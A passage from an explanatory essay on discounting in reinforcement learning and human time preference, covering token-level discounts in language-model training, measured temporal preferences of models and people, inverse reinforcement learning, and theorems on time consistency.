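| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became shorter in every case, and accuracy usually held or improved. Among these harder tests, accuracy fell only on Olympiad, by 1.2 points for Phi-4 and 0.4 for Qwen. Differences this small could be noise, and so could some of the gains. AIME has 30 questions, so Phi-4's improvement there is less than two extra correct answers per attempt. Even if the Olympiad drop is real, it doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a safe γ exists. Ayoub and colleagues note that each problem has its own critical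 discount, and that a γ safe for a whole collection has to exceed the highest of them. They chose γ by accuracy on the training problems, and some Olympiad problems may need a value closer to 1.

The defender can count this as a success, because a fixed discount worked without anyone having to believe that a correct answer loses value with each token. But two features of the case made this possible. Ayoub and colleagues could measure accuracy separately and stop lowering γ when accuracy began to fall. They also wanted shorter answers for their own sake, and they point out that the discount amounts to a small penalty per token, so to that extent it was part of the goal.

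### One horizon for several tasks

If γ is a tool, one would like to know how much the best setting varies between tasks. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* reports tests on three tasks in a simple grid world, in which the agents learned with a discount but the experimenters scored them by total undiscounted reward:

- In foraging, the agent collected 40 items scattered over the grid. Effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best.
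- In goal-reaching, it had to reach a goal worth 40 points while avoiding lava. Horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well.
- In the four-room task, it had to reach a prize worth 36 points before a deadline and then gather small rewards from the rooms. A horizon of 128 steps was best.

The best horizon also changed within a task. In foraging, the best horizon doubled from 16 to 32 steps when the items were further apart, and it increased again when there were fewer items to find. In goal-reaching, planning with no discount was among the worst settings, even though the score had no discount. This supports the idea that γ helps learning in ways unrelated to preferences.

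A designer who had to pick one γ for all three tasks could still have done quite well. A horizon of 32 steps, or γ ≈ 0.97, was among the best settings for foraging, within the good range for goal-reaching, and only slightly below the best in the four rooms. The usual 0.99 would have been a worse choice for foraging. But the three tasks share the same sort of grid and the same three movements, and they all last at most a few thousand steps. A general-purpose agent's tasks would differ far more, and there is no reason to expect their good ranges of γ to overlap.

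The paper proposes learning several value functions, each with a different discount, and training a small network to weight them in each state. The experimenters switched the task every 4,000 episodes and, at each switch, reset how much the agent explored and gave it a learning rate chosen for the new task. Under these conditions, the mixture earned returns of 36 to 40, comparable to those of the best single discount for each task. It was not fully reliable, because in five runs of the four-room task the network put most of the weight on poor discounts, though the agent still reached the main prize.

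### Why a discount over tokens is not a discount over months

Ayoub and colleagues used ordinary training as their baseline. It sets γ to 1 and gives the reward for correctness at the end of the response. The steps in this training are tokens, so γ relates to the length of the text, not to the dates the text mentions. It does not follow that a model trained this way cares equally about all future times, or that one trained at γ = 0.9999 is impatient.

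At γ = 0.9999 per token, the reward for 300 tokens of correct advice has a weight of 0.97, whether the advice is about lunch or a pension that starts in 30 years. Converting tokens into seconds doesn't make the discount reflect when the consequences matter to the user. At 50 tokens per second, a reward would lose half its weight in a little over two minutes, but nobody who sets a token discount is trying to say how much the user's next two minutes matter. Consequences that arrive after the response ends affect training only if the human or automated grader takes them into account.

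A model's discounting over months and years must therefore come from elsewhere, presumably its training text and its graders' judgments. Researchers have begun to measure it by asking models to choose between sooner and later rewards, as psychologists do with people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard 27-choice questionnaire and fitted the hyperbolic curve 1/(1+kt) to the answers. The models had k below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people, so they discounted three to eight times less steeply. At those rates, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for people and after more than 200 for the models.

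This patience was not stable, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues could alter it without changing a discount factor. When they had the models reason step by step before choosing, a small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) became more biased towards the present, while one with 8 billion became more patient. Adding a vector to the smaller model's internal activity as it ran also shifted its choices, raising the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4.

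Other tests found similar inconsistencies. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting. A model with 4 billion parameters accepted less extra payment as the delay grew, which no ordinary discount curve can produce. A larger model from the same family required more, as expected, but hardly discounted short delays. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how far a prompt could shift a model's choices towards the future or the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to, but adapted only partially to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for.

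Model size and quality make a large difference to whether a model follows a stated time limit. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a stated deadline. If the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model still chose the larger sum about half the time in those cases, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. The strongest models in the test, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. But this tests reasoning, and doesn't show how models weigh the present against the future when both options are possible and the user hasn't expressed a view.

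For agents built from language models, then, the defender is right that γ is a tool and needn't match anyone's time preferences. But these agents still choose between sooner and later outcomes, and setting γ to 1 doesn't determine what they choose. A developer who wants an assistant to weigh next month against next year in a particular way has to train or instruct it to do so, and then test whether it does.

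### What "default" can mean for a tool

If the discount is a tool for learning, its default value is a starting point. A designer tries γ = 0.99, checks the resulting policy against the real objective, and adjusts. Jiang and colleagues automated this process by testing each candidate discount on held-out data, and their method came close to the best fixed value at every amount of data they tried. Fixed discounting is easy to defend as this kind of default because it is simple, the standard algorithms support it, and a bad value does little lasting damage if someone notices and changes it.

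However, the defence assumes a real objective to check against. Ayoub and colleagues used accuracy, and the grid-world experiments used total reward. Jiang and colleagues used an evaluation discount of 0.99, which is itself a fixed discount, and they took it as given. Separating the two discounts therefore answers the question only for the planning discount. The household still has to decide how much a leak in ten years counts before anyone can tell whether planning at 0.99 serves it well. Whether a single γ can express that decision depends on how the household values the future.

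## Do people discount the future at a fixed rate?

If people discounted the future at a fixed rate, a designer could measure that rate for the household with the leaking roof and calculate the evaluation discount from it. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure such rates for decades. The published estimates that Frederick and colleagues collected in 2002 ranged from −6% a year to infinity, and newer studies agreed with each other no more closely than older ones did. Some of this spread comes from differences in method, but some follows regular patterns. The best documented pattern is that the measured rate falls as the delay grows.

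### Rates that fall with the delay

In 1981, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want after a delay to be as happy as with 15 dollars now. Their median answers imply a different γ for each delay:

| Delay | Amount as good as $15 now | Annual discount rate | γ per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | 345% | 0.750 |
| 1 year | $50 | 120% | 0.905 |
| 10 years | $100 | 19% | 0.984 |

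If people discounted at a fixed rate, every number in the last column would be the same. At a constant 0.750 per month, they would have asked for about 470 dollars after a year and about 15 quadrillion dollars after ten years.

Several researchers have fitted curves to answers like these, and hyperbolic curves fit better than fixed discounts. But the discount rate may stop falling early. Among studies with an average delay of more than a year, Frederick and colleagues found almost no relation between the length of the delay and the discount rate. Economists often use a formula with roughly this shape, which gives an immediate reward its full weight and a reward t steps away a weight of βδ^t. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, any delay cuts the weight by 30%, and each step cuts it by a further 1%. If people's preferences look like this, a fixed γ of 0.99 is right for every choice between two later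 dates and wrong only when one option is immediate. But an agent that acts at every step constantly faces immediate options, which weakens this defense of a fixed γ.

### Ten now or fifteen in a week

Suppose someone discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per week, so that a reward t weeks away has weight 1/(1+t). Offered 10 now or 15 in a week, they compare 10 with 15/2 = 7.5 and take the 10. Offered 10 in 52 weeks or 15 in 53, they compare 10/53 ≈ 0.19 with 15/54 ≈ 0.28 and choose the 15.

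No fixed γ fits both choices. The first requires 10 > 15γ, so γ must be below 2/3. The second requires 15γ⁵³ > 10γ⁵², which simplifies to 15γ > 10, so γ must be above 2/3. For this person, the extra week halves the reward's weight today but reduces it by less than 2% a year from now, whereas a fixed discount would reduce it by the same proportion both times. As the year passes, they prefer the 15 until the 10 is one week away, when both are worth 5, and after that they prefer the 10.

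A k of 1 per week is unusually high. The typical figure for people given earlier, 0.013 per day, is about 0.09 per week. Someone with that k would wait a week for the 15, but their preference still reverses when the amounts are closer together. They would take 10 now over 10.50 in a week, but choose 10.50 in 53 weeks over 10 in 52 weeks.

Many experiments have found that people may prefer, for example, 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, but also 100 now to 110 tomorrow. Pigeons make similar choices about food. Frederick and colleagues caution that the people in these experiments made both choices in one sitting. The experiments therefore show that people rank near and distant pairs of rewards differently. Few experimenters have brought participants back a month later to see whether they changed their minds.

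### Size, losses and the order of events

The measured rate also depends on how much money people are waiting for. Thaler's respondents were on average indifferent between 15 dollars now and 60 in a year, between 250 now and 350 in a year, and between 3,000 now and 4,000 in a year. These answers imply yearly discount factors of 0.25, 0.71 and 0.75. A defender of fixed discounting can reasonably reply that γ applies to rewards, and money isn't reward. If 60 dollars brings less than four times the satisfaction of 15, the true discount factor for the small sum is higher than 0.25. Gretchen Chapman tested this in 1996 by measuring how much people valued different sums. After she corrected for these valuations, discount rates were substantially lower and the effect of size was much smaller.

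Choices about losses are harder to explain by discounting. Under any γ below 1, a loss counts for less the later it comes, so an agent should always postpone it. But people discount losses less than gains, and in many studies a substantial share of participants preferred to take a loss immediately.

People also like things to get better over time, which conflicts with a γ below 1. George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman asked people to choose between wages that fell from $27,000 to $23,000 over five years and wages that rose from $23,000 to $27,000. At γ = 0.9 per year, the falling wages are worth about $103,200 and the rising ones about $101,500, but most people preferred the rising ones. In a later study by Chapman, 82% to 92% of people preferred headaches that lessened over time to headaches that worsened, with the same total pain. Only a γ above 1 would fit these choices, yet similar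 people demand extra money to wait for a single payment, which implies a γ below 1.

Some other findings conflict with every discount function, so they aren't evidence against a fixed rate in particular. Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people to plan five Saturday evenings. When the plan included one French dinner and four evenings at home, 89% put the dinner on the third weekend and 11% on the first. When the plan also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, only 51% put the French dinner on the third. If the value of a plan is a sum of separately weighted evenings, the lobster dinner adds the same amount wherever the French dinner goes, so it can't affect the choice. People seem to care how the treats are spaced, which calls for a different reward or a richer description of the state. People's valuations also depend on how the choice is framed. Those who expected a video recorder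 in a year would pay 54 dollars on average to get it now, but those who expected it now demanded 126 dollars to wait a year.

### The same patterns in 61 countries

Most of these experiments took place in rich countries, often with students. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) put similar questions to 13,629 people in 61 countries. They first offered each person a choice between about a tenth of their country's average monthly household income now and 10% more in a year. In the United States this meant 500 dollars now or 550 later. They raised the later amount for people who took the money now and lowered it for people who waited. They used the answers to set up tests for five known departures from fixed discounting.

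Every country's sample discounted the future, and 54% of participants showed at least one of the five departures. The most common, at 40%, was treating losses differently from gains. About 14% became more patient when the sums were larger, and about 11% discounted two separate years more than the same two years as a whole. Differences between countries explained no more than 20% of the variation in how strongly people discounted.

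The other 46% may not discount at a fixed rate either, because each test had only a few questions and someone who always takes the immediate money passes all of them. High inflation was associated with stronger discounting of gains but fewer of most kinds of departure from a fixed rate, probably for this reason. Inflation also gives people a sensible reason to take cash now that has little to do with how they value their own future. All the choices were hypothetical, although Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that people choose similarly when the money is real.

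### Choices about money and preferences about life

Most of this evidence concerns money, and people don't have to spend money when they receive it. Someone who can save and borrow freely at 4% should take whichever payment is worth more at that rate, however impatient they are, and spend the proceeds whenever they like. Their choices would then reveal only the interest rate, not their preferences. In practice, people with savings in the bank often prefer 100 dollars today to 150 in a year, so they aren't doing this calculation, but it is unclear what they are doing instead.

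People who choose a smaller payment now over a larger one later may doubt that the later payment will arrive. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered people 100 florins now or 110 in a month, and 82% took the 100. When each payment had a 50% chance of arriving, 39% chose the 100. Halving both chances shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about amounts and delays, so people seem to prefer immediate money partly because it is certain.

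Daniel Read questioned whether the discount rate falls with delay. In 2001 he measured discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month periods within them. The rates for the three periods were roughly equal, as they would be under a fixed discount. Yet people discounted more over the three periods combined than over the 24 months measured as a single interval, which is inconsistent with any discount function. Thaler's rates may therefore have fallen because his intervals got longer rather than because they reached further into the future.

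### Is the pattern a calculation error?

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether people discount hyperbolically because valuing delayed payments is hard. In one task, participants said how much money now was as good as, for example, 50 dollars in 12 months. In a matching task, they valued "50 dollars shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking took off 4% of what was left and the experimenters paid immediately. The second task has correct answers, such as 30.64 dollars for 12 shrinkings and 1.62 dollars for 84.

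Participants undervalued money that had shrunk a few times and overvalued money that had shrunk many times. This is the hyperbolic pattern, and it was 86% as strong as in the task with real delays. People who made larger errors in one task tended to give more extreme answers in the other (a correlation of 0.34). A standard analysis of the shrinking task gives β = 0.85, which economists would normally take as a clear bias towards the present, although no option in the task lay in the future.

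Enke and colleagues supported this with two other kinds of evidence. They asked 645 people to rate their confidence in each valuation and repeated some of the questions. For decisions that people made confidently and consistently, the fall in the discount rate was a tenth as large as for the rest, so the researchers conclude that errors cause at least 90% of the fall. That figure assumes that confident people differ from others only in making fewer errors. In the last experiment, the researchers wrote the dates or amounts as arithmetic problems and set a 25-second time limit. Participants became less sure of their answers, and the hyperbolic pattern grew stronger.

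When Enke and colleagues moved both payment dates four or six months into the future, the measured annual discount rate fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. This drop was unrelated to how sure people were, and the shrinking task showed the opposite effect. So people do seem to give immediate rewards extra weight, but much less than the earlier studies suggested.

The matching-task method has its critics. Oprea had used it before to argue that errors also explain how people choose between gambles. Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed those data and found that the result came from the 75% of participants who had answered comprehension questions wrongly. Oprea replied that some of their criticism refutes claims he didn't make. The dispute is a reason to be cautious about the 86%, although it is about risk, and the evidence from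 confidence and from harder questions doesn't rely on matching tasks.

### Should an agent copy people's mistakes?

This research gives defenders of fixed discounting a strong reply. If people discount hyperbolically mainly because they miscalculate, an agent that serves them should calculate correctly rather than imitate them. Enke and colleagues similarly think public policy should reduce these errors rather than accommodate them.

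Enke and colleagues showed only that people would look hyperbolic even if their real preferences had a fixed rate. They didn't show that the real preferences have one, or what the rate is. People also stand by some of their choices after reflection. Loewenstein and Sicherman explained to their participants that, with saving, the falling wages would let them spend more every year, but the participants still preferred the rising wages. They may have doubted that they would save, which is a good reason to prefer rising wages. Shane Frederick and Read found that the gap between discount rates for 10 dollars and 1,000 dollars grew when people judged both sums one after the other. If people saw the gap as a mistake, we would expect them to narrow it when they could compare their answers.

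To correct people's mistakes, an agent has to tell them apart from preferences, and behaviour alone doesn't settle which is which. The person who takes 10 now over 15 in a week, but 15 in 53 weeks over 10 in 52, could be any of these:

- someone with hyperbolic preferences who made no mistake
- someone with γ = 0.9 per week who was wrong to take the 10
- someone with γ = 0.5 per week who was wrong to choose the 15

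The agent should respect both choices in the first case, persuade the person to wait in the second, and bring the distant payment forward in the third. More choices of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, because each can also account for those choices as preference or as error.

Favouring the simplest explanation of people's behaviour is not enough to separate their preferences from their errors, as Skalse and Abate (2024) describe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a program that learns both together from the same behaviour in this way always has degenerate solutions available. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the errors in a separate step and ran into serious practical difficulties. Some outside information about which choices are mistakes therefore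 seems necessary. Enke and colleagues' question about confidence is a promising source, since people can often tell when they are guessing.

### What a wrong discount costs a learner

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their behavior, and most of its algorithms assume that the person discounts at a fixed rate. Suppose instead that someone discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1 per week, and is indifferent between 10 units now and a repair that will benefit them in ten weeks. The benefit has a weight of 1/11, so it must be worth 110 units to them. A program that assumes γ = 0.9 per week gives it a weight of 0.35 and infers a value of only 29. If the program instead uses γ = 0.5, which matches the person exactly for a delay of one week, it infers 10,240. An assistant using the first estimate would trade the benefit for 30 units today, while one using the second would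 give up 10,000 units to get it.

Knowing the person's true discount curve doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) studied people who discount in any way and who choose better options more often, but don't always choose the best. They proved that even unlimited observations of this behaviour may not reveal enough about the reward to determine the best policy under a different discount.

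For example, the person with k = 1 can take 10 now or start a job that pays 15 in a week, which is worth 7.5 to them. If the job instead pays 3 in a week but starting it brings immediate enjoyment worth 6, it is still worth 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 to them, so they choose it equally often. An assistant that plans at γ = 0.9 to correct their impatience values the first job at 13.5 and the second at 8.7. It should accept the first job and take the 10 over the second, but it can't tell from the person's choices which job it has observed.

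The theorem covers nearly every task that ends, provided the person's discount over the first step differs from the one the assistant plans with. If the two agree on the first step but differ later, the problem still arises in some tasks. It also arises when both discounts are fixed but different, such as 0.5 and 0.9, so the result doesn't count against fixed discounting in particular. But if people discount hyperbolically, no fixed γ can match them at every delay.

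The defender's reply is therefore more demanding than it seemed. An agent that only imitates people can use any reward that reproduces their behaviour, as both rewards in the example do, but one that plans with a better discount than theirs needs the true reward. It could look for that reward by watching the person in other situations, such as when the job pays nothing, or by asking whether they enjoy the work. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* notes that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for people who discount at a fixed rate.

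Another approach is to estimate the shape of the discount from a series of decisions instead of assuming it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* includes a method for this, but tests it on two simulated problems and no human data. The learner also needs a model of how people plan when their preferences change. They may stick to an early plan, abandon it without having expected to, or anticipate the change, like someone who declines a gym membership they know they won't use.

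No such model will be completely right. Skalse and Abate point out in their 2024 work that a full account of how behaviour relates to preferences would answer many of psychology's main questions. They therefore ask how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the models improve. A better model of discounting is therefore useful even if it is imperfect.

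### When people hand out the rewards

People can also teach an agent directly, by rewarding it as it acts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone investigated which discount factor suits these rewards. Nearly all earlier researchers had used low discount factors, such as 0.7 or 0.9, without explaining why. One group had used 0.99, but with steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away had a weight of only 0.13.

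Knox and Stone first used records of 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill, pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. They built a model from each record to predict the trainer's rewards, then let a new agent learn from it with various values of γ. All 19 agents got the worst possible score at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. The agents still collected more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

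The likely reason is that people praise more than they punish. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment in total. An agent that earns an average of 0.5 per step by driving in circles can expect a discounted return of 50 at γ = 0.99 if it never stops, whereas reaching the goal ends the rewards. Knox and Stone watched five of the failed agents, and all five were going in circles.

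Those trainers had taught agents that maximized only the next reward, and they might have trained a more far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 new people train an agent to cross a small grid, with γ set in advance to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agents again did worse as γ rose, and the difference between 0 and 1 was highly significant. Some trainers tried to adapt. One at γ = 0.9 reported that the agent responded only to punishment.

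The trainers pressed the key to comment on what the agent had just done, but the algorithm treated each comment as reward to accumulate, so these failures don't show that the trainers were impatient. Setting γ to 0 fits that use of the key, but the agent then learns only which actions the trainer approves of. If someone blocks the usual route, it has no goal from which to work out another. Knox and Stone tested only tasks that end at a goal, where the loss from circling is greatest. Their result doesn't apply when a grader scores only the finished work, as with the language models discussed earlier, because an agent can't collect that reward again by going in circles.

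## Does consistency over time require a fixed discount?

Someone who plans to wait a week for 15 units, but takes 10 when the day comes, has gone against their own plan. This seems a poor trait to build into a machine, even if many people have it. A defender of fixed discounting can therefore argue that an agent should keep to its plans unless it learns something new, and that only a fixed discount seems to guarantee this. The argument rests on a theorem that Robert Strotz published in 1955. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender traces the formula's status as a rule of rationality to that theorem, since Samuelson had offered no argument for it beyond convenience.

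### Why other discounts lead to reversals

The theorem assumes that a reward's weight depends only on how far away the reward is when the agent decides. Write d(t) for the weight at a delay of t steps, with d(0) = 1. The proof is short:

1. Let γ stand for d(1). The agent is then indifferent between γ units now and 1 unit one step later, because both are worth γ.
2. Move both rewards n steps further into the future. The sooner one is worth γ × d(n), and the later one is worth d(n+1).
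3. Suppose the later reward is worth more. The agent will still prefer it if the sooner reward grows by some tiny amount. But n steps later, when the sooner reward is due at once, that tiny amount breaks the tie and the agent takes the sooner reward. If instead the sooner reward is worth more in step 2, a tiny addition to the later one causes the opposite reversal.
4. An agent that never reverses must therefore have d(n+1) = γ × d(n) for every n. This makes d(2) equal to γ², d(3) equal to γ³, and so on.

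Conversely, a fixed discount never causes a preference reversal. Delaying two rewards by n more steps multiplies both their values by γⁿ, which doesn't change which one is worth more.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved a more general result in *Time Consistent Discounting* for agents whose discount may change as they get older. Such an agent is consistent exactly when its weights at any later time are its original weights for the remaining dates, all multiplied by the same number. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. Strotz's result follows if the weights depend only on delay.

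The theorem gives no reason to prefer one γ over another. An agent with γ = 0.5 is consistent, and so is one with γ = 1, which doesn't discount.

### Paying for a gym and staying home

Skalse and Abate illustrate the effects of inconsistency with a three-step example. The agent can buy a gym membership, with a reward of −1, or go home, with a reward of 0. If it buys the membership, it can exercise at the next step, with a reward of −16, or go home. If it exercises, it gets the benefits one step later, with a reward of 30. It discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so rewards at the three steps are weighted by 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

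At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better, even though the agent has learned nothing new.

What happens next depends on how the agent deals with its own changes of mind, and Skalse and Abate define three ways of doing so:

- A naive agent makes the best plan at each step and assumes that it will carry the plan out. It buys the membership and then goes home, which is worth −1 as judged at the start.
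- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and does the best it can given them. It foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it goes home without buying, for 0.
- A resolute agent, which commits to its first plan and ignores later preferences, buys and exercises, for 1.

With a fixed discount, all three coincide. An agent with γ above about 0.59 buys the membership and uses it, and one with a lower γ never buys it, so neither buys it and then stays home.

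The resolute agent does best as judged by its preferences at the first step, but it isn't obvious why those preferences should override later ones. It also has to keep track of time, because the right action in a given state can depend on when the agent got there. The sophisticated agent's best choice now depends on its later choices, and sometimes several complete patterns of choice with different values are stable, meaning that each choice is best given the later ones. Lattimore and Hutter take this as another reason to avoid inconsistent discounts.

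A naive agent can also do much worse than waste a membership fee. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward only once, at any step, and the reward grows the longer the agent waits: 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. The agent gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next one, and none to later rewards. A naive agent with these weights always prefers to wait one more step for the slightly larger reward, so it never collects anything. A sophisticated agent with the same weights waits once and takes 2/3, while an agent with a fixed γ of 0.9 waits twice and takes 3/4.

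As Lattimore and Hutter point out, chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have this kind of discount. These programs rarely get stuck this way because few games reward endless delay. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent whose successive discounts are nearly consistent loses little by changing its plans. A rounding error in γ is therefore harmless, and a defender of fixed discounting has more reason to worry about large inconsistencies than small ones.

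### Can other people exploit a reversal?

Callender describes the usual complaint about reversals as a worry about exploitation. In the earlier case, someone with k = 1 per week has been promised 10 units in 52 weeks. A trader offers to replace the promise with 15 units in 53 weeks, for a fee of 0.05 today. The later reward is worth 0.28 to them today and the sooner one 0.19, so they pay. After 52 weeks, the trader offers 10 units immediately in exchange for the 15 due next week, for a fee of 2. The 15 units are now worth only 7.5 to them, so they pay again. They end up with the 10 units they were first promised, minus 2.05 in fees.

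This works only on a naive agent. A sophisticated one would foresee the second trade and turn down the first, and a resolute one would turn down the second. But a sophisticated agent still has a reason to give something up for a way to bind itself, which a fixed discounter never needs. In the gym example, it would give up almost 1 unit at the start for a contract that forced it to exercise.

Exploitation is also a strange standard for choosing a discount, because it leaves out losses that don't involve a change of mind. An agent with a fixed γ of 0.9 per week would give up 100 units due in a year for half a unit today. A trader could make far more from this agent than from the one that reversed, yet the complaint doesn't apply to it, because it would approve of the trade at the time and never change its ranking of the two rewards. Callender notes that on the usual view a high discount rate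 is the person's own business, but that is hard to accept when an assistant is trading away someone else's money.

### Consistency, stationarity and invariance

The proof assumed that weights depend only on delay. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, makes clear how much this assumption contributes, by separating three properties that economists had often run together:

- Time consistency means that the ranking of two dated rewards stays the same as time passes.
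- Stationarity, which Koopmans studied in 1960, means that the ranking someone holds today stays the same when both rewards move later by the same amount.
- Time invariance means that someone asked next year about rewards at given delays will answer as they do today.

Stationarity concerns a single day's preferences, so it can't by itself show whether someone will keep to a plan, which involves preferences on two different days.

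Any two of consistency, invariance and stationarity imply the third. Suppose an agent is consistent and invariant, and prefers 10 units now to 12 in a week. By invariance, it will have the same preference in a year. By consistency, it must already prefer 10 units in a year to 12 in a year and a week. This is stationarity, and for an agent that adds up weighted rewards, stationarity means a fixed discount. An agent that lacks invariance can be consistent without being stationary.

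Ordinary preferences can be consistent over time without being stationary. Tenants who will move out at the end of June may prefer a small repair in May to a large one in July, when they will be gone. If both repairs came four months earlier, in January and March, they would prefer the large one. Their preferences aren't stationary, but they are consistent, because the tenants rank May against July the same way all year. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with an example about when to drink wine. He finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity.

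Halevy also tested the distinction by asking students to choose between 100 dollars and a similar sum a week later, then asking them again four weeks later. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 48% were consistent, and about a quarter of those weren't stationary. Another 21% were stationary but changed their minds when the time came. So a person whose answers fit a fixed discount on one day may not keep to their plans.

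### Discounts tied to the date

By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, an agent can be consistent over time without a fixed discount if it assigns a weight to every date in advance, in any pattern, and keeps using those weights. In the simplest case, the agent gives full weight to rewards before a known shutdown date and none to rewards after it.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, recommends weighting rewards roughly by the inverse square of the time step. One version gives step t the weight 1/(t(t+1)). Step 51 then has 50/52 of the weight of step 50 whether the agent compares them at step 1 or at step 50, so its preference between rewards at those steps does not reverse as time passes. The proportional drop from one step to the next shrinks as the agent ages. The next step has a third of the present step's weight at step 1 and 98% of it at step 100.

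With these weights, half of the remaining weight at step k lies within the next k steps, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Hutter likes this because nobody has to choose one time scale in advance. Any fixed horizon is too short for some task. For example, 5 steps are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. This should appeal to the designer of a general-purpose agent, who doesn't know what tasks are coming.

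Raising γ as the agent gets older doesn't make its plans consistent over time. If an agent uses γ = 0.9 this year and 0.99 next year, it will then disagree with the plans it made this year. Dated weights avoid this because the agent's early plans already use the weights it will use later.

Defenders of a fixed discount can fairly object that dated discounts have drawbacks. A young agent with Hutter's weights is very short-sighted. The agent also has to know its age, and if an engineer resets its clock, it will reverse its preferences like any other inconsistent agent. Two copies started in different months will make different choices when given the same offer. A fixed discount avoids these problems because the best action depends only on the state.

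A date alone also seems a poor reason to value one reward over another. If an agent cares less about 2031 than about 2030 by some arbitrary amount, its consistency doesn't make that amount sensible. This is a good reason to want invariance when nothing relevant changes between dates. But often something does change, as it does for the tenants or for an agent that learns about its own prospects over time.

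### When the risk of ending is unknown

Sozou (1998) showed in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* that an agent's preferences can look hyperbolic because it is unsure how likely the process is to end before a reward arrives. The simplest case shows why such an agent need not reverse its preferences as time passes.

1. Suppose the process ends at a constant rate λ. The chance that it lasts for t steps is e^(−λt), which is a fixed discount with γ = e^(−λ).
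2. The agent doesn't know λ. It thinks that low rates are likelier than high ones, and describes its belief by the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has mean k. Statisticians call this an exponential prior.
3. The agent averages the survival chance over this belief. The average is (1/k) × ∫e^(−λ(t+1/k))dλ, taken over all λ from zero up, which equals 1/(1+kt). This is hyperbolic discounting.
4. Suppose the process has now lasted n steps. High rates have become less plausible, so by Bayes's rule the agent multiplies its old density by e^(−λn). The new density has the same form as the old one, but its mean is k/(1+kn).
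5. A reward t steps further on therefore has weight 1/(1+kt/(1+kn)), which equals (1+kn)/(1+k(n+t)).

The last expression is 1+kn times the weight the agent gave the same reward at the start, 1/(1+k(n+t)). Every remaining reward gets the same multiplier, so no ranking changes. The agent satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition and keeps to its plans.

In the earlier choice between 10 units in 52 weeks and 15 in 53, an agent that starts with k = 1 initially prefers the 15. After 52 weeks k has fallen to 1/53, so the extra week reduces the value of the 15 only to 14.7, and the agent waits. An agent that kept using k = 1 would take the 10.

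The same happens in the gym example. After one step, k has fallen from 1 to 1/2, and the benefits one step later have weight 2/3. Exercising is now worth −16 + 20 = 4, so the agent exercises as planned.

The table compares how different agents weigh a reward at step 51, as a share of the weight they give to step 50:

| Discount | Judged at step 1 | Judged at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, γ = 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
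| Dated, 1/(t(t+1)) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Unknown risk, k = 1, with updating | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1, without updating | 0.980 | 0.500 |

Only the agent in the last row can reverse its preferences. It starts with the same weights as the agent in the row above, so asking both to rank future rewards on a single day would not distinguish them. Some people may resemble the agent that stays consistent. Halevy suggests that beliefs about risk can explain the 13% of students who were consistent without being stationary. For example, a student may at first doubt that the experimenter will pay, but become willing to wait once the experimenter has shown up for four weeks.

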